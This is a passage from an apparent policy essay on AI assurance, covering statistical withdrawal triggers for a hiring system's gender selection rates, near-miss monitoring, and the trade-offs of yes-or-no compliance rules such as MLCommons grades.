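Suppose 300 men and 300 women apply each month, and the system selects 20% of each group in the long run. If the employer has to withdraw the system whenever women's monthly selection rate falls below four-fifths of men's, chance alone will trigger a withdrawal in about 9% of months. Over a year, there would be about a two-in-three chance of at least one withdrawal, even though the system selects both groups at the same long-run rate.

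The employer could wait for stronger evidence and withdraw the system only when the whole 95% interval is below 0.80. But if an update cut women's selection rate to 14%, reaching that point would typically take about seven months, and more than 2,000 women would have applied by then. A standard could use both triggers. The sensitive one would start an investigation, in which someone reads a sample of rejected applications, and the slower one would force a withdrawal even if the investigators found nothing.

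For safety, the trigger can sometimes be simpler, such as stopping all the robots after one injury. Near misses would give an earlier warning, but Bisconti and Galisai note that they often become visible only when someone examines the logs. A provider that monitors its own product may prefer not to examine them closely. It could also define a near miss so narrowly that few events count. The employer also needs a way to manage without the system. If it has dismissed the recruiters who could read CVs by hand, it will be reluctant to withdraw the software regardless of the monitoring results.

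### The case for yes-or-no rules

All this takes time and expertise. An inspector who can check a log in an afternoon may need weeks and several specialists to judge a safety case. If a regulator can do only a few such reviews, most vendors can expect that nobody will read their safety cases closely.

Vendors benefit from clear rules too, because they can find out whether they comply before they spend money on a launch. Clear rules are also easier to enforce. A court can readily fine a company for keeping no log, but a company with a weak safety argument can find an expert to defend it. Discretion also lets certifiers compete by being lenient. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, warned that such a "race to the bottom" could produce unfounded certificates and undermine trust in the sound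 ones.

People also have to decide whether to buy or use a system, and MLCommons gives each chatbot a single overall grade partly to help those without technical training make such yes-or-no decisions. MLCommons (2026) has announced plans for a simpler risk label for the same kind of reader. An employer that buys only chatbots graded "Good" or better is using that grade as a pass mark, set at one and a half times the reference system's rate of harmful answers. The employer has probably never considered whether that threshold is right.

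An employer deciding whether to deploy the ranking system has more than two options, though. It can use the system only for warehouse jobs, or only with a recruiter who reads every rejection. Each option is a yes-or-no decision, but a bare "pass" doesn't help the employer choose between them. A sharp limit also treats nearly identical systems differently. Under the model clause, a system whose interval starts at 0.801 passes and one whose interval starts at 0.799 fails. A vendor that has passed also has little reason to improve. Printing the ratio and its interval beside the verdict would take almost no work and would let buyers reward a vendor that did better than the limit.

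A yes-or-no rule might even have helped with the Nimrod. If nobody could have signed off the aircraft's safety case while any hazard remained open, the fire risk would have delayed its approval. But people who believed the aircraft was safe could have marked the hazard "closed" without fixing the pipe, so someone would still have had to read their reasons for closing it.
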